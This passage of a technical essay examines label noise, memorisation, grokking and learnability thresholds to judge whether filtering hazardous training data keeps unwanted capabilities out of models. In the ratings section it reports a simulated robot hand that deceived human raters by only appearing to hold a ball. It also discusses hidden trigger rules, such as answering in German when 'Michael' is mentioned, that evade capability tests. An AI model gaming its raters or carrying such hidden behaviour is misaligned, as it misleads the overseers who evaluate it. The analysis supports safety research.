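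This supports the distinction between contradicting data and unrelated data. The network can give random labels to random pixels without changing how it labels photographs, whereas CIFAR-100 pictures contain edges, fur and wheels that it also uses to classify CIFAR-10. A football report is presumably more like white noise than a mislabelled photograph in its effect on what a model learns from the 1,000 missed virology documents. If so, the other 99,999,000 documents in that corpus dilute the signal far less than you would expect from their number.

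### Random noise in language-model training

A similar pattern appears in text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on web text mixed with random tokens. Loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% when 5% of the data was random, and by about 1% when 20% was. They argue that random sequences almost never occur in real text, so learning what to predict after gibberish does not interfere with predicting what follows English. However, loss did not capture all the effects of noise. A model trained on noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens had a lower loss than one trained on evenly spread noise, but in one of two set-ups it scored 1.4 points below the model trained on clean text on text classification.

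Peng and Jin kept real passages as input but replaced next-token labels with random tokens, so the noise contradicted the text. With half the labels wrong, GPT-2's loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, much more than in Ru and colleagues' experiments. But a model that had learned English just as well and matched the noisy label frequencies would give every real next token half its former probability. That alone adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, nearly all of the observed 0.72 increase. The noise therefore seems to have made the model less confident without much reducing what it learned.

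The noise did make training harder, and Peng and Jin had to use batches twelve times the usual size to get training to converge. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights. They inserted random tokens into clean text and repeated each run 20 times, counting a run as diverged if its loss rose sharply and never recovered. A model with 540 million weights never diverged at 30% noise but always did at 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily. One with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs at 5% noise, while no run on clean data diverged. Noise drawn from five different tokens disrupted training more than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary.

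A developer could not use this divergence as a defence against an unwanted capability, because a diverged model is useless for everything else too. Divergence can also be prevented. Zhang and colleagues eliminated it in the model with 540 million weights by adding QK-layernorm, a step that keeps some of the network's internal values from growing too large.

A model's starting weights also affect how much noise it tolerates. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained a billion-weight model on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences generated by random recurrent networks. When they then trained it on text with 15% noise, it needed 49% fewer text tokens to reach the final loss of a model without this warm-up. In smaller models, a warm-up on unstructured tokens barely helped. The advantage from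 the artificial sequences developed during the noisy training, as the models warmed up on them gradually stopped using corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens.

### Are human rating errors harmless?

Developers also train models on human ratings, and raters make mistakes. In *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the character Simplicia cites the MNIST experiment with 20 noisy labels per clean one and asks why, if networks cope with that, biased ratings would lead to human extinction and not just to slightly worse performance.

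The standard reply in the comments is a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors. One commenter imagines raters who share a false belief and reward a model for repeating it, even though the model has read papers that refute it. In a real case, a simulated robot hand trained on human judgements moved between the camera and a ball so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball.

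Forum users then disagreed about what the structured-noise experiment implied. Some pointed out that the right label had always been at least tied for most common, and that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when it was tied. They argued that a network would therefore learn the wrong answer wherever raters usually prefer it. Others replied that frequently mislabelling one digit as another is already a predictable error, and that accuracy had hardly changed as this error became more common.

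The steady accuracy is weak evidence that the network ignored the error. If people label 20% of 1s as 7s, a network can learn this error exactly, giving "7" a probability of 20% for every 1, and still score perfectly because "1" remains its top answer. The sceptics of Simplicia's argument are right about this experiment. Robustness to label noise protects against errors that are in the minority on each kind of input, but not where the usual rating is wrong.

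Even so, rating errors are not necessarily fatal. A second dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, is about how wrong the ratings are. One participant argues that an approximation of human preferences is good enough only if it is roughly right everywhere, and that ratings are sometimes spectacularly wrong. The other suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy situations might specify the concept of happiness well enough that the remaining errors don't matter. Label-noise experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether a model applies what it learned from good ratings to cases where the ratings are bad.

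In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems that each appeared with one correct and one false solution, and then measured how the models divided their probability between the correct solution and all the false ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

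When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a 59% share. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was 49%, so the correct solution had no advantage. The results were similar in models with up to 3 billion weights. If the false answer depended on a single digit of the problem, which the model could learn to read, the correct share fell to about 44%. Even then, the correct solution remained more probable than the particular false one in the training data. Krestnikov found one exception, a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct share was 56%. Krestnikov first explained the preference for correct solutions by how hard random errors are to compress, but has since withdrawn the experiments meant to show this, so the reason is unknown.

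The frequency of consistent errors mattered a great deal. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a smaller model preferred the false solution in 72% of problems, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model with 86 million weights still gave the correct solution 36% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency. False documents about viruses would therefore probably interfere with learning from the 1,000 accurate ones mainly if the false documents agreed with each other.

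## How a network memorises noise and learns a rule at the same time

In most of the label-noise experiments described so far, the same picture appeared many times with different labels, so no network could fit them all. An ordinary dataset usually gives each input one label, right or wrong, and a network may train on the same example many times. It can then memorise the wrong labels as well as learn from the right ones.

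In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training picture in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained several standard networks on them. Every network learned at least 99% of the random labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. On ImageNet, a network learned 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks learned the regularity that remained and memorised the rest. They still fitted every label, and their accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the share of random labels rose.

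In classical theory, a model generalises because it cannot fit every possible labelling. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from these experiments that the rules a network can reach in training do not form a simple class, although networks generalise well on natural data. Memorising the labels takes little storage. A random label from ten classes contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, or about a tenth of a bit for each of the 1.65 million weights in one of the networks.

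### Which comes first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn real data differently from noise. They trained a network from 100 random starting points, each time for a single pass over the data. The network classified many real examples correctly in almost every run or incorrectly in almost every run, whereas examples made of random pixels differed only by chance in how often it classified them correctly. The researchers concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise individual examples later.

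Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 40% of the labels. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled pictures, but with more training it switched to the wrong labels. They attribute the switch to changes in the size of the examples' gradients. Early in training, the gradients are all similar in size, so the correctly labelled majority sets the direction. Once the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a cat, a correct label adds a push of only 0.01 to that score, while the wrong label "dog" on a similar cat adds a push of 0.99 the other way. The wrong labels then dominate training. Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a simple linear model.

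Later work showed that the order can be reversed. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic and on MNIST, using the whole training set for every gradient step, and found that the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones in the first few passes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, attribute this in arithmetic to chance repeats among the wrong labels. In the kind of addition they studied, each second number gives a different correct answer for a fixed first number, so the first number alone does not help predict the answer. Random answers sometimes repeat, and a link such as "if the first number is 5, answer 12" then fits several wrong examples at once. Stopping training early is therefore not a reliable way to learn the rule without the noise.

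### Grokking with wrong answers in the data

Arithmetic is useful for these experiments because researchers know exactly what the rule is. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so with a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97², or 9,409, possible sums. Networks trained on some of these sums can show grokking, in which they reach perfect accuracy on the training sums while failing on all others. They learn the rule only after much more training, often suddenly.

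Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, replaced some of the training answers with random ones. Their main network had one layer of 500 neurons between input and output. They varied the share of the addition table used for training from 10% to 90%, and the share of those answers that they corrupted from 0% to 90%. They sorted the results by whether the network reproduced the wrong training answers and whether it got unseen sums right.

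| Phase | Reproduces the wrong training answers | Gets unseen sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Yes | Yes |
| Partial inversion | Some of them | Yes |
| Full inversion | No | Yes |
| Memorisation | Yes | No |

"Inversion" means that accuracy is higher on unseen sums than on the training labels, the reverse of the usual order. Doshi and colleagues required at least 90% accuracy for a "yes" in the last column.

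The network trained on half the table with 35% of those answers corrupted, so it saw about 3,060 correct sums and 1,650 with random answers. Without any measure to discourage memorisation, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training labels and the unseen sums, which means it had learned to add and had also memorised the random answers.

Doshi and colleagues then added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. At a strength of 5, the network memorised only some of the wrong labels. At 15 it memorised none, and its training accuracy levelled off near 65% because it gave the true sum for the mislabelled examples. At 20 it learned the rule and then lost it as all its weights shrank towards zero. Networks with very little training data or very noisy data memorised everything and never learned to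 add.

### Which neurons hold the rule

In a network that has learned modular addition, each neuron's weights rise and fall in a wave across the numbers 0 to 96. For inputs a and b, the neurons together give each candidate answer c a score of roughly

(1/N) · Σ_k cos(2π f_k (a + b − c)/97),

where N is the number of neurons and f_k is the frequency of neuron k's wave. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 97 and every cosine equals 1. For any other c the waves are out of step and mostly cancel.

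Doshi and colleagues could therefore identify neurons that contribute to the rule by how closely their weights follow a single wave. They measured this with the inverse participation ratio, Σ q_f², where q_f is the share of a weight pattern's strength at frequency f. The ratio is high when most of the strength is at one frequency and falls to 1/97 when the strength is spread evenly across all frequencies.

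In the coexistence phase, the neurons formed a high-ratio group and a low-ratio group. Doshi and colleagues tested what each group did by removing neurons one at a time. When they removed the neurons with the lowest ratios first, the network gradually lost the memorised wrong answers but still got unseen sums right. When they started with the highest ratios, it lost the ability to add but kept the wrong answers. Weight decay worked by turning low-ratio neurons into high-ratio ones. They found that it had a similar effect in a deeper network and in a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network used for language models.

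Liu and Lu found that the rule and the memorised answers were less cleanly separated in similar networks with up to 4,097 neurons and a modulus of 113. After training on data in which 80% of the answers were wrong, the networks did poorly on unseen sums. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the accuracy of the largest networks rose to nearly 100%. Removing whole neurons helped much less. Many neurons therefore encoded the rule in their strongest frequency and the memorised answers in the rest.

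Memorised answers can depend on the rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. The network first learned to add and later memorised the wrong answers, but it still partly computed the correct sum on the mislabelled examples. When the researchers read off the answer's first digit partway through the network, it matched the true sum in about half of these cases, and the final layer replaced it with the memorised digit. The network stored the wrong answer to 3536 + 4028, which the training data gave as 6108, as a small correction to its method of adding. One important neuron's activity on that sum fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its response to other sums stayed much the same.

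Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, studied image classifiers that had memorised partly shuffled labels. A simple classifier built on a network's internal activity, using only the same corrupted labels, was often more accurate on new images than the network itself. In many cases, the researchers could give the network that accuracy by editing its last layer's weights, without further training. A model that fails a test for an unwanted capability may therefore need only a small change to pass it.

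### Why a rule can be cheaper than a list

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain grokking by comparing two solutions a network can learn. It can memorise its training answers, or it can learn the rule that produces them. They compare how large the weights must be for each solution to give answers with a certain confidence. Memorising requires larger weights as examples are added, while the rule covers new examples without larger weights. Memorising therefore needs smaller weights than the rule when the training set is small, but larger weights when it is large. They call the size at which the two solutions need equally large weights the critical dataset size. Above it, a network that has already memorised its data can still reduce its weights by switching to the rule, and weight decay pushes it to do so.

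Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, count the information in n random answers as n · log₂ V, where V is the number of possible answers. With 97 possible answers, each takes 6.6 bits. Suppose a short program for modular addition takes 500 bits, or about 60 characters of text. The program then takes fewer bits than a list of the answers for any training set with more than 75 sums.

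If e of the n answers are wrong, the rule alone no longer reproduces the data. One can store the rule, mark which examples are exceptions and list their answers, which takes about

500 + n · H(e/n) + e · log₂ 96 bits.

Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the cost per example of marking the exceptions.

| Training sums | Wrong answers | Bits for a full list | Bits for rule and exceptions |
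|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | 330 | 500 |
| 4,704 | none | 31,000 | 500 |
| 4,704 | 35% | 31,000 | 15,700 |
| 4,704 | 80% | 31,000 | 28,700 |

The third row corresponds to Doshi and colleagues' main case. Storing the rule together with all the exceptions takes half as many bits as storing a list of the answers, which may be why a network can learn the rule and memorise the noise at the same time. Even with 80% of the answers wrong, the rule saves more bits than it takes to store.

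Varma and colleagues tested their theory on addition with a modulus of 113. Networks that memorised random answers needed larger weights as the training set grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. They also took networks that could already add and trained them further on a small part of the addition table. When that part was below a critical size, the networks went back to memorising and their accuracy on other sums collapsed. The critical size was the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicts. They then trained new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 sums, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with only partial accuracy on the remaining sums, including one at 83%.

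The bit count is only a rough guide to what a network will learn. A critical size near 1,500 would mean that a network needs about 10,000 bits to store the rule, instead of 500. In Liu and Lu's data with 80% wrong answers, the rule would save only about 4,200 bits, yet their networks learned it. Networks can also grok without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete.

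Whether a network memorises or learns the rule first also depends on how long each takes. Song and Ye found that small transformers with ample capacity to memorise their training sums often learned the rule straight away, because memorising would have taken longer. Their fitted formula gives a memorising time of about 37 passes over the data when the answers would fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A larger model has more spare capacity and so memorises faster, which makes it more likely to memorise first and learn the rule later.

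### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

Developers could try to keep unwanted material out of a model by discouraging memorisation in general. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this reduces accuracy. By Feldman's definition, the degree to which a model memorises an example is

P(correct on the example | trained with it) − P(correct on the example | trained without it),

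where "correct" means matching the label in the data, even if that label is wrong.

Natural data usually has a long tail, meaning it contains many kinds of input that are each very rare. A collection of bird pictures, for example, might include one picture of an unusual species from an odd angle. Memorising that picture is useful if its kind makes up about 1/n of all pictures, where n is the size of the training set, because others like it will turn up in use, but not if it is an outlier that will never recur. These cases can't be distinguished from a single example, so a learner has to memorise the outliers too to avoid missing the useful examples.

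In Feldman's calculation, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds of input, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. If the learner cannot work out their labels from other examples, failing to fit them lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points. A learner can detect a wrong label when there are many similar examples to compare it with. But when an example is the only one of its kind, its label is still the best available guess, so an accurate learner has to memorise it even when it is wrong.

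Experiments partly support this. Feldman cites classifiers trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example. They reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on pictures of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for ordinary training. Private training also adds random noise, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole gap. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports support from image and language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

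An unwanted fact that appears in only one of the 1,000 missed virology documents is like the unusual bird. According to the review *SoK* (2023), mislabelled examples and useful examples from rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. Hazardous facts are presumably just as hard to tell from harmless rare ones, so a training method that discards them would also discard much of what a model knows about obscure subjects. Memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025).

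### A rare rule inside a good model

In Doshi and colleagues' coexistence case, a test on unseen sums would show nearly perfect accuracy and would not detect the 1,650 memorised exceptions. Those exceptions were random, so storing them takes as many bits as possible. Suppose instead that they all followed a second rule, such as "add one to the answer if the first number is below 34". They would still cover about 35% of the table, but storing the rule would take perhaps a few hundred bits instead of about 15,000. A network with room for the random exceptions would easily have room for this rule. It would still give the right answer to every sum whose first number is 34 or more, so a test that used only those sums would miss the second rule.

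Good performance on the main task is therefore no evidence that a model has ignored a rare rule in its training data. The language model described earlier, which answered in German only when a question mentioned Michael, is a real example. Weight decay may not do much to remove such a rule either. It removed random exceptions because each one needed its own share of the weights, whereas a rule that covers many examples needs only a small share in total.

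It is less clear whether memorising is as harmless to the main task in larger models. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 eventually fitted nearly all its corrupted labels, but its accuracy on new pictures fell as the noise increased. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same decline. Unlike addition, photographs have no exact rule that a network can learn completely from part of the data. This difference probably matters little for a rare unwanted rule, because any loss of accuracy from 0.001% of a corpus would be too small to notice.

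Large language models also see much of their text only once or a few times, whereas the arithmetic networks passed over the same small table thousands of times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models with up to 1.5 billion weights and estimated that such models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached this capacity, then memorised less as they learned more general patterns. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens can store only about 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot memorise most of its training data.

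The model could still memorise a small part of the 1,000 missed virology documents. If they contain a million tokens and each takes about 3 bits to store, they would fill around 0.01% of the model's capacity, although all the other training data competes for the same space. The arithmetic experiments suggest that a model with few documents on a subject will tend to memorise them, and that with more it will learn something it can apply to new questions. They don't show how many documents this would take for a subject like virology. The change may be more gradual there, since Varma and colleagues attribute the sudden transition in arithmetic to the lack of anything between a pure list and a complete rule. A real subject has many partial rules, and a model could learn some of them from far fewer documents than the whole subject would require.

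## Signals that are present but hard to find

A network may fail to learn a rule even when its training data contains enough information to identify it. Theorists therefore distinguish the statistical threshold, which is the amount of data some method would need to find the signal given unlimited computing time, from the computational threshold, which is the amount a practical method needs. The two are close for some rules, but for others the gap is so large that a model could be trained on millions of examples of an unwanted rule without learning it.

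### A direction hidden in noise

Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction in which data varies most, has an exactly known threshold. Suppose each sample is a list of d random measurements with variance 1, except along one hidden direction, where the variance is slightly higher, at 1 + β. The direction can be any weighted combination of the measurements.

In a finite set of n samples, some directions vary more than others by chance, and with many measurements there are many directions to choose from. Even with no signal, the largest variance that PCA finds is about (1 + √(d/n))². Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that a hidden direction changes this largest variance only if β is greater than √(d/n), or equivalently if

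n > d/β².

The threshold was proved for complex-valued data and conjectured to be the same for real data, which later work confirmed. For d = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 10,000/0.01, or a million samples.

The table uses formulas from *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026). The squared overlap is 1 if PCA finds the hidden direction exactly and 0 if it finds a direction at right angles to the hidden one.

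| Samples | Largest variance, noise alone | Largest variance, with signal | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.303 | 1.303 | 0 |
| 900,000 | 1.222 | 1.222 | 0 |
| 1,100,000 | 1.1998 | 1.2000 | 0.08 |
| 2,000,000 | 1.146 | 1.155 | 0.48 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.064 | 1.111 | 0.89 |

With 900,000 samples, the measured variance along the hidden direction is about 1.1, but chance produces other directions with a variance of 1.22, so PCA returns one of those. Increasing the number of samples from 500,000 to 900,000 doesn't improve the result at all. The formulas describe the limit of very large d, and in real data the change is a little smoother.

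Other methods can't do much better if the hidden direction is equally likely to be any direction. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (2016) shows that no test can then reliably detect the signal below the threshold, although some tests do better than guessing.

Halving β quadruples the number of samples needed, as in the inverse-square law for noisy labels. If only a share s of the samples have the extra variance, β is proportional to s, so the total number of samples needed grows as 1/s² and the number of signal samples among them again grows as 1/s. The other samples vary at random along the hidden direction and act as contradicting data.

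A gap between the two thresholds appears if the hidden direction involves only some of the measurements. In *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*, Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019) studied signals somewhat too weak for ordinary PCA. Fast methods can still find such a signal if it involves up to roughly √d of the d measurements, such as 100 out of 10,000. If it involves 500, an exhaustive search could probably find it, but nobody knows a fast method, and Ding and colleagues give evidence that none exists.

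Similar transitions occur inside neural networks. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) describes how, during training, a direction that matches the rule in the training data separates from the random variation in a network's weights. However, *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) reports that in one small attention model, directions that stood out in some of the weights were unrelated to the rule, so a direction that stands out is not proof of learning.

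The threshold may also matter little for what a network mainly learns. In the experiments in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), the signals were at least 20 times stronger than the weakest detectable one. A capability that appears in 0.001% of a corpus would presumably produce a far weaker signal than these.

### Parity, where a partly right answer earns nothing

Parity is the standard case of a rule that takes few examples to identify but a lot of computation to find. Each input is a string of d random bits, some of which are relevant. The label is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

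Suppose the relevant bits are numbers 3, 7 and 12. A learner that has identified only bits 3 and 7 predicts the label correctly 50% of the time, the same as if it had identified none of them, because bit 12 is 1 half the time and reverses the label whenever it is. The learner does better than chance only when it has identified all three bits.

With clean labels, a learner can find the relevant bits by algebra. If it adds two inputs bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, then adding their labels the same way gives the correct label for the new input. The learner can combine examples until only one bit is 1, and the resulting label shows whether that bit is relevant. Slightly more than d examples are usually enough.

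Wrong labels ruin this method. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that the sum of j labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^j / 2.

At a noise rate η of 0.25, the sum of two labels modulo 2 is correct 62.5% of the time. The sum of ten is correct 50.05% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Solving for the rule algebraically with 100-bit inputs requires adding dozens of labels.

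The noise adds much less to the amount of data needed in principle. Angluin and Laird's bound gives about 2,400 examples for 100 bits at η = 0.25, since every wrong parity errs on half of all inputs. But the learner would have to compare about 10³⁰ possible parities to find the one that fits best.

Statistical queries don't solve the problem either. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of one query with all of them add up to at most 1. A query with tolerance t may therefore rule out no more than 1/t² candidates, which is 10,000 at t = 0.01. If 10 of 100 bits are relevant, there are 17 trillion candidates, and the learner needs at least 1.7 billion queries.

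Blum and colleagues found a faster method that uses far more data than the minimum. For 100 bits, it could work as follows:

1. Draw 134 million examples and divide each input into four blocks of 25 bits.
2. Sort the examples into groups with identical last blocks. In each group, add one example to all the others and discard it, which turns the last block of the rest into zeros.
3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. At least 33 million sums remain, each made from eight original examples and with non-zero bits only in the first block.
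4. Look for a sum in which only the first bit is 1. One exists about 63% of the time, and its label shows whether that bit is relevant.

At η = 0.25, the label produced by combining examples is right only 50.2% of the time, so the learner has to repeat the procedure on new examples at least about 65,000 times and take a majority vote. This takes roughly ten trillion examples, though 2,400 contain enough information. In general, the method needs 2^O(d/log d) examples and about as much time. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains that the method depends on combining as few examples as possible, because the combined label's advantage over chance shrinks exponentially with the number combined.

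Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN) a foundational assumption for many encryption methods. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) designed two-layer neural networks that beat classical algorithms on short inputs with very noisy labels, such as 26-bit inputs with 49.8% of the labels wrong.

### How gradient descent finds a small parity

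The problem is easier if only a few bits are relevant. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. They used new, correctly labelled examples at every step. With a suitable step size, every kind of network learned the rule perfectly in at least a fifth of its runs.

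Gradient descent succeeds because the weights on the relevant bits get slightly larger gradients. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the k relevant bits. For a neuron that switches on when most of its inputs are +1, the gradient for the weight on a particular bit depends on the average of the label times that bit, over the inputs that switch the neuron on. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. Whether the neuron is on correlates very weakly with both products, but more strongly with the shorter one, which makes the gradients larger for the relevant bits.

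For even k, Barak and colleagues show that this difference is about d^(−(k−1)/2). By the inverse-square law, it takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples to detect. For 100-bit inputs, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Relevant bits | Possible sets | Clean labels needed in principle | Examples to detect the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | about 12 | 100 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | about 22 | 1 million |
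| 6 | 1.2 billion | about 30 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 17 trillion | about 44 | 10¹⁸ |

The networks' accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose quickly, but the relevant weights had been growing all along. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million trials, which suggests that the networks were not searching at random, since a random search would sometimes succeed early. A developer who tested a model at intervals for a capability learned this way might see no sign of it until shortly before it appeared.

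Networks can also learn from fewer examples by training on the same ones repeatedly. Barak and colleagues found that networks trained on a fixed set much smaller than d^k often memorised it first and learned the parity later, as in grokking.

### The information exponent

A related theory covers single-index models, in which the label depends on a single direction in the data. The label is y = g(w · x), where x is a list of d random measurements, w is a hidden direction and g is a fixed function. An untrained network starts in a random direction, whose overlap with w is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. How fast it improves depends on how strongly the loss varies with the overlap when the overlap is this small.

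*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) measures this with the information exponent ℓ. When the overlap m is small, the loss falls in proportion to m^ℓ, so the pull towards w is proportional to m^(ℓ−1). The table gives the initial pull and roughly how many examples gradient descent needs if it uses each one once.

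| ℓ | Example of g(z) | Relative pull at m = 0.01 | Examples needed, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tanh z | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | z² − 1 | 0.01 | 92,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.0001 | 100 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 0.000001 | 1 trillion |

The amount of data needed scales as d for ℓ = 1, d log d for ℓ = 2 and d^(ℓ−1) for larger ℓ, ignoring constants and some logarithms. A weaker pull requires more steps, and smaller ones, so that random errors don't outweigh it. When ℓ is at least 2, the network uses nearly all its data to reach a noticeable overlap, then learns the rest quickly.

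Many of these training examples are needed only because of the training method. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, reduced the number required from d^(ℓ−1) to d^(ℓ/2) by averaging the loss over nearby directions. For ℓ = 4 and d = 10,000, that is a reduction from a trillion examples to 100 million.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, found a larger saving by using the same data twice. They trained a network on y = z³ − 3z with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. The network learned nothing when each step used a new batch, but had a clear overlap with w after two steps on the same batch.

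The first step makes the weights depend on each example's label, so the second step responds to a transformed version of the label. If the label is y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, which doesn't reveal the direction, but the average of y³z is 324, which does.

Reuse did not help in the same way with z⁴ − 6z² + 3. This polynomial has the same value at z and −z, so no transformation of the label shows which way w points. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) report in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that efficient methods can still learn most such symmetric rules from a number of examples proportional to d. They note that rules which stay hard after any transformation of the label are usually finely tuned and become easy after a small change, with parity as the main exception.

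Large language models train on much of their pretraining text only once, so the higher one-pass figures may apply better to pretraining than to fine-tuning, where developers often repeat the data. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) finds that ordinary gradient descent still needs about d^(ℓ−1) steps when it does not reuse examples.

Noise can widen the gap between the thresholds even for rules that are otherwise easy. Defilippis and colleagues study symmetric single-index rules with random noise added to the labels. When λ, the ratio of signal power to noise power, is small, the data needed in principle grows as 1/λ, but the best efficient method in a broad class may need 1/λ². Power is the square of amplitude, so cutting the signal's amplitude tenfold divides λ by 100. The data needed then rises 100-fold in principle, as the inverse-square law predicts,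 but may rise 10,000-fold for the efficient method. In such cases, noise protects against an unwanted rule better than the inverse-square law predicts.

### Why partial hints make learning cheap

Suppose 10 of 100 bits are relevant. A learner that must find all 10 at once has to choose among 17 trillion possible sets. If the data instead rewards it for finding the first bit, then the second, and so on, it has at most 100 candidates at each stage and 955 in total.

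A rule can contain such stages. Write the bits as +1 or −1 again and compare the labels

y = x₁x₂x₃ and y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first rule is a parity, so knowing only some of its bits doesn't help the learner predict the label. With the second rule, the average label is +1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so the learner can find x₁ without knowing the other bits. Among examples with x₁ = +1, the label is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, whose average depends on x₂. Once the learner knows x₂, it can find x₃ in the same way. Theorists call a rule with this structure a staircase. In one-pass training, the amount of training needed depends mainly on the leap, which is the largest number of new bits the learner has to find at once, and much less on the total number of bits in the rule. The leap is 1 for this staircase and 10 for a ten-bit parity.

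Worked solutions can turn a rule with a large leap into one with small leaps. If each training example for a parity also showed the running result after every relevant bit, the learner could find the bits one by one. So removing explanations from a corpus while leaving the final answers might protect against some capabilities much better than one would expect from the number of documents removed.

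### Which behaviours should need the most signal

By this reasoning, the hardest behaviours to learn are those that depend on a combination of features, none of which is informative alone. For example, a model might be trained to answer in German if the user is called Michael or it is the weekend, but not if both are true. If half the users were called Michael and half of all days fell on a weekend, neither feature alone would predict the language.

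Real data is rarely so balanced. With two weekend days out of seven, Michael gets German answers on 71% of days and everyone else gets them on 29%, so the name alone strongly predicts the answer's language. Accidental correlations like this probably make most behaviours much easier to learn than a parity.

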